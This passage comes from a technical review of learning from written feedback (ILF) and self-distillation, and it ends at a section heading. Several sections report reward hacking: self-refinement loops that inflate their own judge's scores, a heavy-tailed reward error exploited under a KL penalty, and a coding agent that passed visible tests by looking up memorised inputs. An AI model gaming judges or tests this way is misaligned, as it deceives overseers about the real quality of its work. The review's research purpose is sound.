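Many papers had treated this formula as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is only an upper bound, which is accurate when a batch rarely contains the same answer twice. In their counterexample, a model gives two answers equally often and one is better. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as the batch gets larger. The formula also overestimates the divergence when unit tests are the judge, because many programs get the same score. If a refiner succeeds 19% of the time, keeping a random working program gives a divergence of log(1/0.19), or 1.66, compared with the formula's 2.43 for a batch of 30.

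The bound limits the size of the change but not its direction, so the policy can get worse even when the divergence is small. The same derivation shows that selection can't make any answer more than N times as likely as it was under the refiner, because the density N u^(N−1) never exceeds N. This limit is more useful against judge error. With batches of five, a flaw found in 1 of every 10,000 refinements reaches at most 0.05% of the training set, however highly the judge rates it. The limit gives little protection against common flaws, such as padding.

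### When a KL penalty doesn't help

Reinforcement learning usually guards against judge error by penalising divergence from the starting model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty can fail completely. The paper treats the judge's reward as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of large errors shrinks more slowly than any exponential as error size grows.

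Suppose that under the starting model the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy could raise the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%, which adds at least 10 to the average reward with a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the probability of errors above a million to 1 in 100,000 instead adds at least as much reward with a KL divergence of only 0.0003. Using still larger errors makes the divergence as small as one likes, so even under a strong KL penalty a policy can get a huge reward with no gain in quality. If the tail shrank exponentially, as e^(−t), each of these changes would require a KL divergence of about 10.

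Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit. Whether the error is heavy-tailed or light-tailed makes much the same difference when one keeps only answers above a reward threshold, which is closer to what ILF does.

ILF has no KL penalty, but its rewards are bounded between 0 and 1, which rules out this particular failure. The judge can still make ordinary errors, and a wrong summary scored 0.91 ranks above a right one scored 0.90.

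The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to be light-tailed. A search found strings with high scores, but the starting model was extremely unlikely to write them. Using the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Gao and others had nevertheless found in earlier experiments that optimising against small reward models lowered true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality aren't independent in practice, in which case light tails are not enough to prevent this.

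### Revision loops that please their own judge

When one model writes both the critiques and the scores, the refiner receives direct instructions for raising its score. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studied this with college application essays. For five rounds, one copy of GPT-3.5 scored an essay against a rubric and wrote feedback, and another copy revised the essay. Three human annotators graded each version without seeing the other versions.

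The judge scored the revised essays much higher than human annotators did. By the last round, human scores had fallen while the judge's had levelled off at a high value. Grammar and punctuation kept improving by both measures. For depth, detail and style, human scores stalled after one revision or declined in later ones. With GPT-4 as both refiner and judge, the judge's scores were still inflated, but human scores rose in the later rounds.

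Shared context seemed to matter. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones. When the author and the judge saw different amounts of the earlier exchange, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant. But the experiment used only 23 starting essays, so it could easily have missed a smaller gap.

Pan and colleagues didn't train a model on the essays, but refine-then-imitate training would. In the ILF summary experiments, FeedME likewise scored its own refinements, but a human wrote the critiques and there was only one round of revision.

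*Pride and Prejudice* (2024) found similar self-bias across six model families. Revision made texts more fluent and closer to the model's own style, but didn't necessarily improve what the task called for, such as translation quality. Larger models showed less bias, and external feedback reduced it significantly. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), rewriting rejected papers to suit a model's reviews raised the model reviewers' average score from 5.66 to 6.02 for papers by people and from 5.79 to 6.09 for papers by models. We can't tell from the higher scores alone whether the papers improved or merely suited the reviewers better.

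### What reduces the damage

Executable tests don't share the refiner's biases, which makes them the strongest judges in the ILF experiments. But they cover only the behavior someone thought to test, and the benchmark that Chen and colleagues used has just three tests per task. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much tests can miss in large projects, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. Coding agents could run the visible tests, which covered individual features, but not the hidden tests, which combined those features in realistic use.

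Every model could pass nearly all of the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were often far lower. For Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points under each of three search strategies. One agent built a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but longer searches didn't reliably close them. The worst gaps grew with project size, so this was probably less of a problem for the short functions in the ILF study.

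Hidden tests are one example of a held-out judge, which plays no part in selection. They can reveal gaming only while they are held out, so an experimenter who starts selecting on them needs new tests to measure the result. Khalaf and colleagues use a more trustworthy judge once, on a sample of answers, to find the batch size or temperature at which true quality peaks. An ILF experimenter could do the same by having people rate every refinement for a few hundred prompts.

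A temperature above zero spreads the choice over several high-scoring refinements. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, it also prevents selection from making any answer more than e^(1/τ) times as likely as before. Selecting from a batch of N already limits this factor to N, so the temperature tightens the limit only when τ is above 0.62 for a batch of five, or above 0.24 for a batch of 64.

In a synthetic test by Khalaf and colleagues, the judge was wrong about only the top 5% of 60,000 responses. In batches of about 50 or more responses, a well-chosen temperature gave about 10% more true reward than picking the top-scoring response.

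In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on simulated robots that chose among 75 possible movements at a time. They deliberately added errors to the simulator that scored the movements.

| Error in the judge | Safe completion, top scorer | Safe completion, best temperature tested |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
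| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% |

Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely, so even the flawed judges helped on average. Most of the benefit disappeared at very high temperatures. Filtering by the judge's safety prediction didn't solve the problem either. With noisy object positions, the number of unsafe choices that the judge had marked as safe rose from 95 to 161 as the number of candidates increased from five to 75.

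Yu and colleagues instead lower the score of unusual answers, where a reward model is least reliable. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and use its prediction error as a penalty. At the largest batch, this raised GSM8K accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%. In ILF, the penalty could discard some of the unusual answers that critiques help find.

### Is written feedback harder to game?

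Chen and colleagues argue that ILF's learning signal is based on process rather than outcome, and they cite earlier work in which process-based feedback reduced reward hacking. Reinforcement learning rewards any output that scores well, without showing the model how to produce one. In ILF, a critique describes what to change, and the refinement gives the policy a specific text to imitate.

This is partly right. Within a round, the policy never searches for high scores itself, and choosing among five refinements can make a flaw at most five times as common. Reinforcement learning can keep exploiting the same flaw for thousands of updates. A human critic can also recognise and object to an exploit, such as a program that returns memorised answers.

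But ILF supervises the process only in a limited sense. The critic comments on a finished answer, the judge scores another finished answer, and the training pair leaves out the steps between them. A refinement that memorises the test inputs would enter the data no matter how good the critique was. Written feedback also raised the judge's scores for the essays in Pan and colleagues' experiment, but it didn't prevent gaming when a model wrote the feedback. ILF's protection therefore seems to come more from its human critics and small batches than from giving feedback in language.

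The 2023 papers didn't test whether ILF leads to less gaming than reinforcement learning. Scheurer and colleagues point to earlier evidence that models trained on human comparisons pick up more undesirable behaviour the further they move from the starting model. ILF moved GPT-3 further than the other kinds of fine-tuning they compared, and they leave open whether ILF carries the same risk. A direct test would train the same starting model with each method against the same judge and have people rate the answers as the judge's scores rise.

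## What happens when refinements use information the model will not have?

A good refiner and an accurate judge aren't enough if the refinements depend on facts only the critic knew. The policy has to answer without those facts, so the best it can do under ILF's loss is to guess, giving each answer as often as it appears among the refinements for that prompt.

Suppose building managers ask a model to write a notice of the next residents' meeting, without giving the date. The model's draft says "date to be confirmed". A critic who knows the date tells the refiner to add it, and the refiner does. Across requests, the meeting falls equally often on 3, 10 and 17 March, and nothing in the request shows which. Every refinement is correct, so an accurate judge gives each one full marks. But the fine-tuned policy receives only the request. Its loss is lowest when it writes each date a third of the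 time, so its notices state a definite date that is wrong two times out of three.

If the right date scores 1, admitting that the date is unknown scores 0.5, and a wrong date scores 0, then the drafts score 0.5, the refinements score 1, and the trained policy scores 0.33. An experimenter who compared the refinements with the drafts before training would have found a large improvement, but training would still have made the model worse.

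### Why the policy learns an average

Let c stand for everything the refiner sees besides the prompt, which in ILF is the draft and the critique. For a given prompt, each context c occurs with probability p(c|x) and leads to refinement y with probability q(y|x, c), after any selection by the judge. Averaging over contexts gives

q(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) q(y|x, c).

Fine-tuning on the refinements minimises the forward divergence KL(q(·|x, c)‖π), averaged over contexts. Since the policy doesn't see c, the same π has to serve every context. To find the best one, split the logarithm inside the divergence in two:

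log [q(y|x, c) / π(y|x)] = log [q(y|x, c) / q(y|x)] + log [q(y|x) / π(y|x)].

Averaging both sides over contexts and their refinements gives

average of KL(q(·|x, c)‖π) = I(y; c|x) + KL(q(·|x)‖π).

The term I(y; c|x) is the mutual information between the refinement and its context. It measures how much the context helps predict the refinement once the prompt is known. It doesn't depend on the policy, so training can't reduce this part of the loss. The other term is zero when π(y|x) equals q(y|x), so the best policy reproduces the average of the refiner's distributions.

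*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) states this result for single-token prediction, and *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves the same split. In the notice example, each context gives one date a probability of 1 and the average gives that date 1/3, so the remaining loss is log 3, or about 1.1 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

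More data or a larger model can't lower this loss on new requests. A policy can reduce it on the training requests by memorising which date went with which request, because ILF stores only one refinement per prompt, but the memorised dates don't help with new meetings.

Hossain and colleagues also show that the averaged distribution is at least as spread out as the refiner's individual distributions are on average. The policy is uncertain about the date, but a reader can see this only by requesting the same notice several times and comparing the dates.

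### The reverse direction

Suppose training minimised KL(π‖q(·|x, c)) instead, again with one policy for all contexts. The average of the terms −log q(y|x, c) is minus the logarithm of a weighted geometric mean, so

average of KL(π‖q(·|x, c)) = KL(π‖g) − log Z,

where

g(y) = (1/Z) Π q(y|x, c)^p(c|x)

and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is now g, the normalised geometric mean of the refiner's distributions. An answer keeps a substantial probability only if every context leaves it some.

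If each context gave a single date a probability of exactly 1, the geometric mean would be zero everywhere and the loss would be infinite, so the table uses a slightly less certain refiner.

| Answer | Refiner told "3 March" | Forward KL learns | Reverse KL learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 0.978 | 0.327 | 0.199 |
| 10 March | 0.001 | 0.327 | 0.199 |
| 17 March | 0.001 | 0.327 | 0.199 |
| Date to be confirmed | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.402 |

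The reverse direction makes the honest answer the most likely one because no critique rules it out completely. This protection is fragile, since the geometric mean would give "date to be confirmed" only about 0.3% if the refiner gave it a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.02. ILF uses the forward direction, so it lacks even this protection.

### When a critique does no harm

In the opening Python example, the word "positive" in the task description already implied the repair. Any competent critic would have led the refiner to much the same program, so the mutual information is close to zero.

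High mutual information isn't always harmful either, because the harm comes from variation that affects whether an answer is correct. If three critics prefer three equally good ways to sort a list, the remaining loss is again log 3, but the policy's program is correct whichever way it uses.

Hard problems fall in between. The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the problem, so a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from being told it. But a real model may be unable to work out the answer, and then a critique that reveals it has much the same effect as one that uses the critic's knowledge of the date. STaR's rationalization carries this risk because it shows the model the correct answer.

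### The imitation gap and self-delusion

Robotics researchers encountered this problem earlier. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review the connection and describe a 2019 driving system that avoided it. A teacher agent learned to drive with the exact layout of the scene as input, and a student agent with only a camera learned to imitate it. This worked because the camera image contained what the teacher knew. Weihs and others showed in 2021 that a student that can't recover the teacher's information averages over what it can't see and can end up with a provably poor policy, a shortfall they called the imitation gap.

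Robert and Qader conclude that extra information is safe if the student can reconstruct it when it is in use after training. They classify critiques aligned with the student's errors as reconstructible, but this depends on the critique's content. The student can reconstruct a critique that points out an overlooked word, but not one that supplies a meeting date the student will not have.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe a further consequence that they call self-delusion. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model then learns from records of the expert's choices that omit what the expert knew. In those records, the opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random because it doesn't know where the prize is.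 It then predicts the prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half, because it treats its own guess as evidence of where the prize is.

The same thing can happen within a single notice. In the training data, the date is always right, so once the policy has written "3 March", it continues as if someone had confirmed the date, and may add that the hall is booked for that evening.

Ortega and colleagues address this by treating the model's own outputs as interventions. In their notation, P(prize in box 1 | box 1 opened) is 1, but P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) is 1/2, because opening a box doesn't change where the prize is. ILF's loss trains the policy to predict each token of a refinement from all the earlier ones, without distinguishing interventions from observations. Ortega and colleagues add that the problem shrinks when the input is rich enough to identify the hidden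 fact, which agrees with the rule from robotics.

### Learning from feedback token by token

Much of the 2026 evidence comes from methods that skip the written refinement. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduced the best known of these, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). One step of SDPO works as follows.

1. The model answers prompt x with an attempt y.
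2. The environment returns feedback f, such as an error message or a failed test.
3. The same model reads x and f and recomputes the probability of every token in y. In this role it is the self-teacher, and it writes nothing new.
4. Training moves the model's predictions without f towards the self-teacher's predictions.

The loss adds up, over the positions t in the attempt,

KL(π(·|x, y before t)‖π(·|x, f, y before t)),

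with the self-teacher's side held fixed. At each position, a possible next token gets the score log [π(token | x, f, …) / π(token | x, …)], which is positive if reading the feedback made the token more probable. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same score, whereas SDPO can single out the line with the bug.

This is the reverse direction, but the geometric mean only roughly describes what SDPO learns, because the feedback depends on the attempt the self-teacher is scoring and the self-teacher changes during training. Hübotter and colleagues also found training more stable with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two distributions symmetrically.

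SDPO scored 48.8% on LiveCodeBench with Qwen3-8B, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback on a failed attempt was a successful one, SDPO averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. But after five hours of training on biology questions, GRPO led by 3 points with both models tested.

An example from Hübotter and colleagues contains a small case of hidden information. The prompt asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, the model writes one that includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The self-teacher correctly locates the part of the code to change, but most readers would take "from 1 to n" to include n. A model that learned this correction for the prompt without the feedback would misread the same request from the next person.

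When run on one very hard programming question at a time, SDPO found solutions with a third as many attempts as repeated sampling. Hidden information does no harm here, because the model only needs to solve the question that the feedback is about.

### Correct answers that make a model worse

Most experiments on hidden information give the teacher a worked solution instead of a human critique. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran the one closest to ILF in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long reasoning before its answers, to build two training sets of 800 correct answers each. The model solved the problems unaided for one set and with a correct solution in its prompt for the other. They removed that solution from the prompt before fine-tuning.

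| Model (accuracy, %) | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Trained on unguided answers | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Trained on solution-guided answers | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

AIME24 has only 30 problems, but the drop in scores is too large and too consistent across the four tests to be noise. A judge that checks only final answers would have marked every answer in both training sets correct.

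The two sets differ in how the model reasons. Kim and colleagues counted words that signal doubt or checking, such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", in answers to 100 moderately difficult problems. Unguided answers contained an average of 183 such words, compared with 9 in solution-guided answers. Because the model could see the solution, it didn't need to try an approach, notice that it was failing and turn back. The fine-tuned model copied this direct style on problems where it did need to search for a solution.

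The guided answers were also much shorter, about 2,000 tokens compared with 12,000, so this comparison can't show whether the missing doubt or the shorter length caused the harm. Either way, the cause differs from the one in the notice example, where the refinements conflicted and the policy had to guess. The guided answers all share the same fault, so averaging doesn't remove it. The policy would learn to skip the search even if the mutual information were small.

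SDPO had the same problem in mathematics. With full solutions as feedback, it lowered the same model's AIME24 score by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7 to 56.0. The loss was smaller when Kim and colleagues removed the reasoning from the solutions and left only the final write-up. Variational Policy Distillation also reports that SDPO collapsed on hard mathematics. But in chemistry, SDPO made the answers shorter and better. Kim and colleagues suggest that dropping expressions of doubt is harmless when the training tasks are narrow and the test resembles them, but hurts performance when the test problems are new.

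Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that models trained to think at length had fewer points where their reasoning could branch as the teacher's prompt included more information. Models trained only to follow instructions hardly changed. Robert and Qader report that the thinking models lost up to 17% of their accuracy in relative terms, while the same kind of information helped instruction-tuned models. ILF's original models wrote short answers without extended reasoning, so they had little branching to lose, but a current model would have more.

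### Where the hidden information matters most

Hossain and colleagues measured how much seeing a solution helps a model. They studied on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), which resembles SDPO but puts a written solution in the teacher's prompt. They cut off a model's attempts at various points and had the model continue them with and without extra information.

| Share of continuations that reach the right answer | Failed attempts, 1.7B model | Failed attempts, 4B model | Correct attempts, 1.7B model |
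|---|---|---|---|
| With the full solution | 77% | 67% | 99% |
| With the final answer only | 61% | 59% | 98% |
| With a solution to another problem | 32% | 37% | 91% |
| With nothing | 37% | 50% | 95% |

Almost all of the advantage was on failed attempts. It came from the content of the solution, since an unrelated solution didn't help. The advantage was smaller in the larger model, at 17 points instead of 40. OPSD's gain over the untrained model also shrank with model size, from 3.05 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.14 at 8 billion.

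These numbers show a conflict in ILF. Critiques are most useful on prompts where the policy fails, but on those prompts the refiner's success is also most likely to depend on information the policy doesn't have. The tests in the code study could show that a repair worked, but not that the policy could have found it from the task description.

Hossain and colleagues' own method, OASIS, samples eight attempts per problem and trains only along the shortest correct one. It gives the teacher a different attempt at the same problem instead of a written solution. Its average gain was between 3.2 and 3.8 points at all three model sizes. However, OASIS requires more sampling and can't train on problems that the model never solves, which are the ones where ILF is most useful.

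### Does the hidden information leak?

Yang and colleagues found a more literal failure when they used OPSD to train Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that takes images as well as text. The trained model began to cite a reference solution it had never been given. In one answer, it contradicted its own calculation, objecting that "the reference solution says" no. These citations became more frequent over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

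Their explanation starts from the split of the loss. Because the mutual information doesn't depend on the policy, the average gradient is the same as if the teacher had been the average distribution all along. But each training step uses only a few examples, each with one particular solution, so its gradient is the average gradient plus a deviation caused by those solutions. The deviations cancel on average, but their size depends on the mutual information and doesn't shrink during training. Early on, the average gradient is much larger than the deviations. Once the policy is close to the average distribution, mostly deviations remain, and Yang and colleagues argue that these push the model to encode links between particular prompts and their solutions.

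The measurements fit this account. The student's divergence from the teacher dropped briefly and then levelled off, whereas it kept falling with a larger teacher that saw the same prompt as the student. But deviations that average to zero don't by themselves move the model in any consistent direction, and every method that trains on small batches has them. Memorisation is a simpler explanation for the links. If each training prompt always comes with the same solution, the model can lower its training loss by learning the pairing.

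Neither explanation is needed for the phrase "the reference solution", because a teacher with a solution in its prompt is more likely to mention one, whatever that solution contains. The phrase is therefore part of the average that the student is supposed to learn. A model trained with ILF could pick up phrases such as "as you suggested" from its refiner in the same way, although these are easy to find and delete before training.

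Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, found no such growth. They trained models to use software tools for customer-service and travel-planning tasks, with hidden information from a stronger model's successful runs. Words such as "hint" and "secret" became more common in text written with that information in view. But when they evaluated Qwen3-8B without it, these words did not become more common over 300 training steps.

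This is reassuring only about the wording, because a search for "hint" would miss a made-up date or a skipped check. The tasks may also have been safer, because a model that needs a customer's order number can look it up with a tool. Penaloza and colleagues also rewarded the model for completing the task, so it wasn't trained by imitation alone.

On the travel-planning benchmark, Qwen3-8B reached 44.1% with their main method, π-Distill, compared with 27.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning. When they trained only the student, on the teacher's text, it learned best from information that improved the teacher's results without changing the teacher's behaviour much. They also tried a method close to ILF, first training the teacher and then fine-tuning the student on the teacher's successful runs. This did better than copying the stronger model's actions alone but worse than copying both its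 actions and its reasoning. They attribute the weaker result to the lack of any signal from failed runs.

### Are critiques safer than solutions?

Kara and Ersoy ran the closest test of critiques, in which step-by-step critiques beat reference solutions by 5 points. Their critic copied the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. By contrast, a teacher that saw the reference solution penalized tokens throughout a fully correct answer, because the reference solved the problem differently and used different words.

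The benefit depended on how the critic wrote its feedback. When the critic wrote "This step is correct" without repeating the step, the teacher marked down correct reasoning. When an attempt had made no useful progress, the critic wrote a complete new solution, and the training signal resembled the one from a reference solution. Kara and Ersoy measured the advantage on only 30 problems and chose each method's best checkpoint by its score on those same problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The critic also saw the reference solution. The result still suggests that a narrow correction carries less hidden information than a full solution.

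### Remedies

Several methods restrict what the teacher sees. *SAPD* (2026) shows the teacher only the step of the reference solution that corresponds to the step the student is learning, while the student still sees all the earlier steps. Robert and Qader describe a comparison in which a strong model taught a weaker one. The score on a Chinese examination benchmark was 63.0 when the teacher had no extra information, 59.5 when it had the final answer, and 71.3 when it had step-by-step hints.

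Other methods limit how closely the student follows the teacher. AR-OPD, which Robert and Qader also review, computes one set of predictions from the first half of a solution and another from the whole, then moves only 60% of the way from the first to the second. This reduced shortcuts by more than 20%. DemoPSD ignores the teacher wherever the teacher and student disagree too strongly. Yang and colleagues' method, RLSD, uses the reward to determine whether to encourage or discourage a token, and the teacher only to determine by how much. It raised average accuracy by 4.69% over the untrained model on five benchmarks and kept improving after OPSD had begun to decline.

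These remedies suit problems whose answers the model could in principle work out. They can't supply a fact it has no way to infer, such as when the residents will meet. In that case, an experimenter has to either add the fact to the stored prompt or keep a refinement that states the fact is missing.

Finding such cases requires a judge that is given only the prompt and the refinement and checks whether the prompt supports each claim. Scheurer and colleagues' judge checked refinements against the critique, so it would have approved all three dates. A second critic could also help by independently reviewing a sample of the same drafts. If the two resulting refinements of a draft disagree on a fact, the prompt probably doesn't determine which is right.

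## What happens when the loop is repeated?

Repeated rounds can keep improving a policy as long as new critiques lead to answers it would not otherwise produce. But repetition also compounds small faults, such as a slight bias in the judge or the accidental loss of a rare good answer. The 2023 papers define ILF as a loop but report only a small test of more than one round, so most of the evidence about repetition comes from related methods.

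### Tilting and filtering with unlimited samples

Suppose that every round has unlimited samples and that the policy learns its training data exactly. As with reward-weighted regression, k rounds of tilting (multiplying by exp(R/τ) and renormalising) then amount to one round at temperature τ/k:

π_k(y|x) = π0(y|x) exp(kR(x, y)/τ) / Z_k(x).

The table applies this to the four-answer example at τ = 1. It also shows a filter that keeps only answers with reward 2.

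| Policy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| One round of tilting | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Five rounds of tilting | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| One round of filtering | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Five rounds of filtering | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Five rounds of training at τ = 1 are in effect one round at τ = 0.2. Doubling τ after every round would keep the effective temperature above 0.5, because the inverse temperatures 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never add up to more than 2.

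C remains three times as likely as D only because their rewards are exactly equal. If the judge scored D at 1.9 instead of 2, five rounds at τ = 0.1 would cut D's probability to about 0.2%, because the effect of even a small reward difference compounds with each round.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies the same process in image generation. Users choose one of K generated images, with probability proportional to exp(reward), and the next model trains on their choices. As K grows, t rounds become equivalent to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at temperature 1/t. The loop converges to the starting model restricted to its highest-reward outputs, which in the example gives probabilities of 0.75 for C and 0.25 for D.

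Filtering reaches that point in one round and then has nothing left to remove, so later rounds can't help on the same prompt. Any further gain has to come from other prompts, either because the policy generalises from what it has learned or because it solves a prompt for the first time and adds a new example. *HexIt* (2026), which trains a model to divide solid shapes into blocks, found fewer newly solved shapes in each round. Extra training on existing solutions made no difference on validation shapes. Singh and colleagues found that three rounds on mathematics problems gave 41.9% accuracy, compared with 40.3% for one round with three times as many samples. Samples from an improved policy therefore helped somewhat more than additional samples from the original one.

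### How filtering can keep working

*RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simplified version of STaR in which filtering keeps improving the policy. Its smallest case has two questions, two reasoning steps and two possible results at each step. The model sees only the result of the previous step, not the original question.

Suppose a problem takes two steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. Its final answer is correct if both steps are right (36%) or if two errors cancel out (16%), so it succeeds 52% of the time. Both steps are right in 69% of those successes, so a model retrained on them gets each step right 69% of the time. Over four rounds of retraining, the success rate rises from 52% to 57%, 72%, 93% and 99.7%.

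The improvement continues because the model can't see the question. A model that could see it would learn to reproduce errors that cancel out. After one round it would succeed every time, leaving the filter nothing to remove, even though 31% of its reasoning would still be wrong. Without the question, the model has to treat the same intermediate result the same way wherever it occurs. Errors that cancelled in one round therefore often fail to cancel in the next, and the filter removes them. Real language models do see the question, so the proof that flawed reasoning dies out may not apply to them.

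With more steps, Chang and colleagues prove that the loop improves the policy if the policy is better than chance at every step, or at all but one. If it is at chance on two steps, nothing improves, because a correct final answer then carries no information about whether either of those steps was right. A critic that can identify the wrong step could make improvement possible in this case, but a filter on final answers can't.

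Chang and colleagues tested the theory on small tasks such as converting numbers to binary, restricting what the models could see as the theory requires. When two steps were at chance, GPT-2 fell well short of the best possible success rate, though it improved more than the theory allows. The models also generally learned faster than predicted, because they exaggerated whatever was most common in their training data. This helps when the most common step is the right one, but when several answers are equally good, it makes the rarer ones even rarer.

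### Where repeated refinement settles

Refinement can change a policy even when every answer in a batch has the same reward, because each round's critiques respond to the current policy's drafts. Suppose that the critic and refiner stay the same throughout and that there is no judge. A wrong draft becomes right with probability r, and a right draft becomes wrong with probability d. If a share g of the policy's answers is right, the share after the next round is

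g(1 − d) + (1 − g)r.

The value of g stops changing when g = r/(r + d). This final level depends only on the critic and the refiner, so a loop that improves a weak policy can harm a strong one. With r = 0.3 and d = 0.1, the loop settles at 75%. A policy that starts at 10% rises to 36% in the first round, while one that starts at 95% drops to 87%.

An accurate judge that could also keep the original draft would reduce d to zero. The loop could still stop improving too early if the critic misses a fault. In the four-answer example, suppose the critic detects the fault in A but not the one in B. The refiner turns drafts of A into B, C and D with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and returns the other drafts unchanged. After one round, the policy's probabilities are 0.60 for B, 0.30 for C and 0.10 for D, and further rounds don't change them. The average reward doubles from 0.70 to 1.40, but the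 best possible is 2. Choosing the best of five refinements would raise the average to 1.66, but it wouldn't help with drafts of B, since all five refinements would be B.

*AuXSpec* (2026) shows how much repair can contribute. It trains a model to write formal specifications for programs. When a judge rejects a specification, its reasons go into the prompt for the next repair. Most rounds allow up to eight repairs. In one round, the judge accepted 2,268 specifications, but only 685 of them had passed at the first attempt. In the last round, 290 of the 298 specifications accepted for one group of problems needed at least one repair. Filtering first attempts alone would have missed most of these specifications.

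### How a rare good answer disappears

D keeps its share relative to C forever if samples are unlimited, but it can vanish by chance if they are finite. Suppose only C and D remain, D has a 7% share, and the next policy learns the exact frequencies in 20 draws. The probability that none of them is D is 0.93^20, or 23%. If that happens, the policy gives D zero probability, and no later sampling or filtering can restore it. The probability that D is gone after two rounds is 40%.

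Population geneticists call this process drift. D's expected share stays at 7%, because the judge prefers neither answer, but eventually one of the two takes over completely, and 93% of the time it is C. On average, the chance that two answers drawn from the policy differ falls by a fraction 1/N each round, where N is the number of stored draws, so it falls by 5% with 20 draws and 20% with five. With one stored answer per prompt, as in ILF, no variety is left after the first round.

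Actual policies learn from many similar prompts at once, so a kind of answer that disappears for one prompt may survive through others. But common sampling settings make the loss systematic. Singh and colleagues generated solutions at a temperature of 0.7. If the choice between C and D depends on a single token, sampling at that temperature reduces D's share from 7% to 2.4% after one round and 0.5% after two, even with unlimited samples. Scheurer and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 but sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. If only two tokens were possible, one with a 4% share would never appear.

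A refiner can bring back a lost answer. If it writes D 5% of the time regardless of the draft, 20 refinements include at least one D 64% of the time, and every round offers another chance. This works only while the refiner keeps producing varied answers. If it is a copy of the policy with a longer prompt, training may reduce its variety too.

More varied sampling can also help. In *From Noise to Diversity* (2026), a mathematics model sampled solutions to problems it seldom solved. Ordinary sampling found at least one correct solution for 23.75% of them. Adding random vectors to the model's input raised that share to 49.68% with the same number of attempts. A model fine-tuned on the larger set of solutions scored 1.66 points higher.

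### What the convergence proofs require

Reward-weighted regression has the strongest guarantee among these loops. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, prove that it reaches an optimal policy when it weights actions by reward. For single answers to a prompt, one round gives each answer the probability

π(y|x) R(x, y) / V(x),

where V is the policy's average reward. The average then rises by exactly the variance of the reward divided by V. In the four-answer example, the variance is 0.61 and the average is 0.70, so one round raises the average by 0.87, to 1.57. The next round adds only 0.16, because most of the answers are now good and their rewards vary less.

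Ferbach and colleagues find a similar relation in their image loop, where the guaranteed gain in the average of exp(reward) is proportional to the variance of exp(reward). Both loops stop improving once every answer the policy writes has the same reward. This can happen at the optimum, but it also happens on a prompt where every attempt fails, which is where critiques could help most.

The proof by Štrupl and colleagues requires a policy that can represent any distribution, exact averages instead of samples, and an initial policy that gives every action some probability. A real loop violates the last two conditions as soon as a finite batch omits the best answer and the policy fits that batch exactly. Štrupl and colleagues also allow only linear rescaling of the reward, because other transformations can change which policy is optimal. Exponentiating the reward is safe for a single answer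 with a fixed reward, because it preserves the ranking of answers.

None of these results covers ILF directly. Its training answers come from a refiner instead of the policy, and the proofs don't guarantee that the refiner improves as the policy does.

### ILF's second and third rounds

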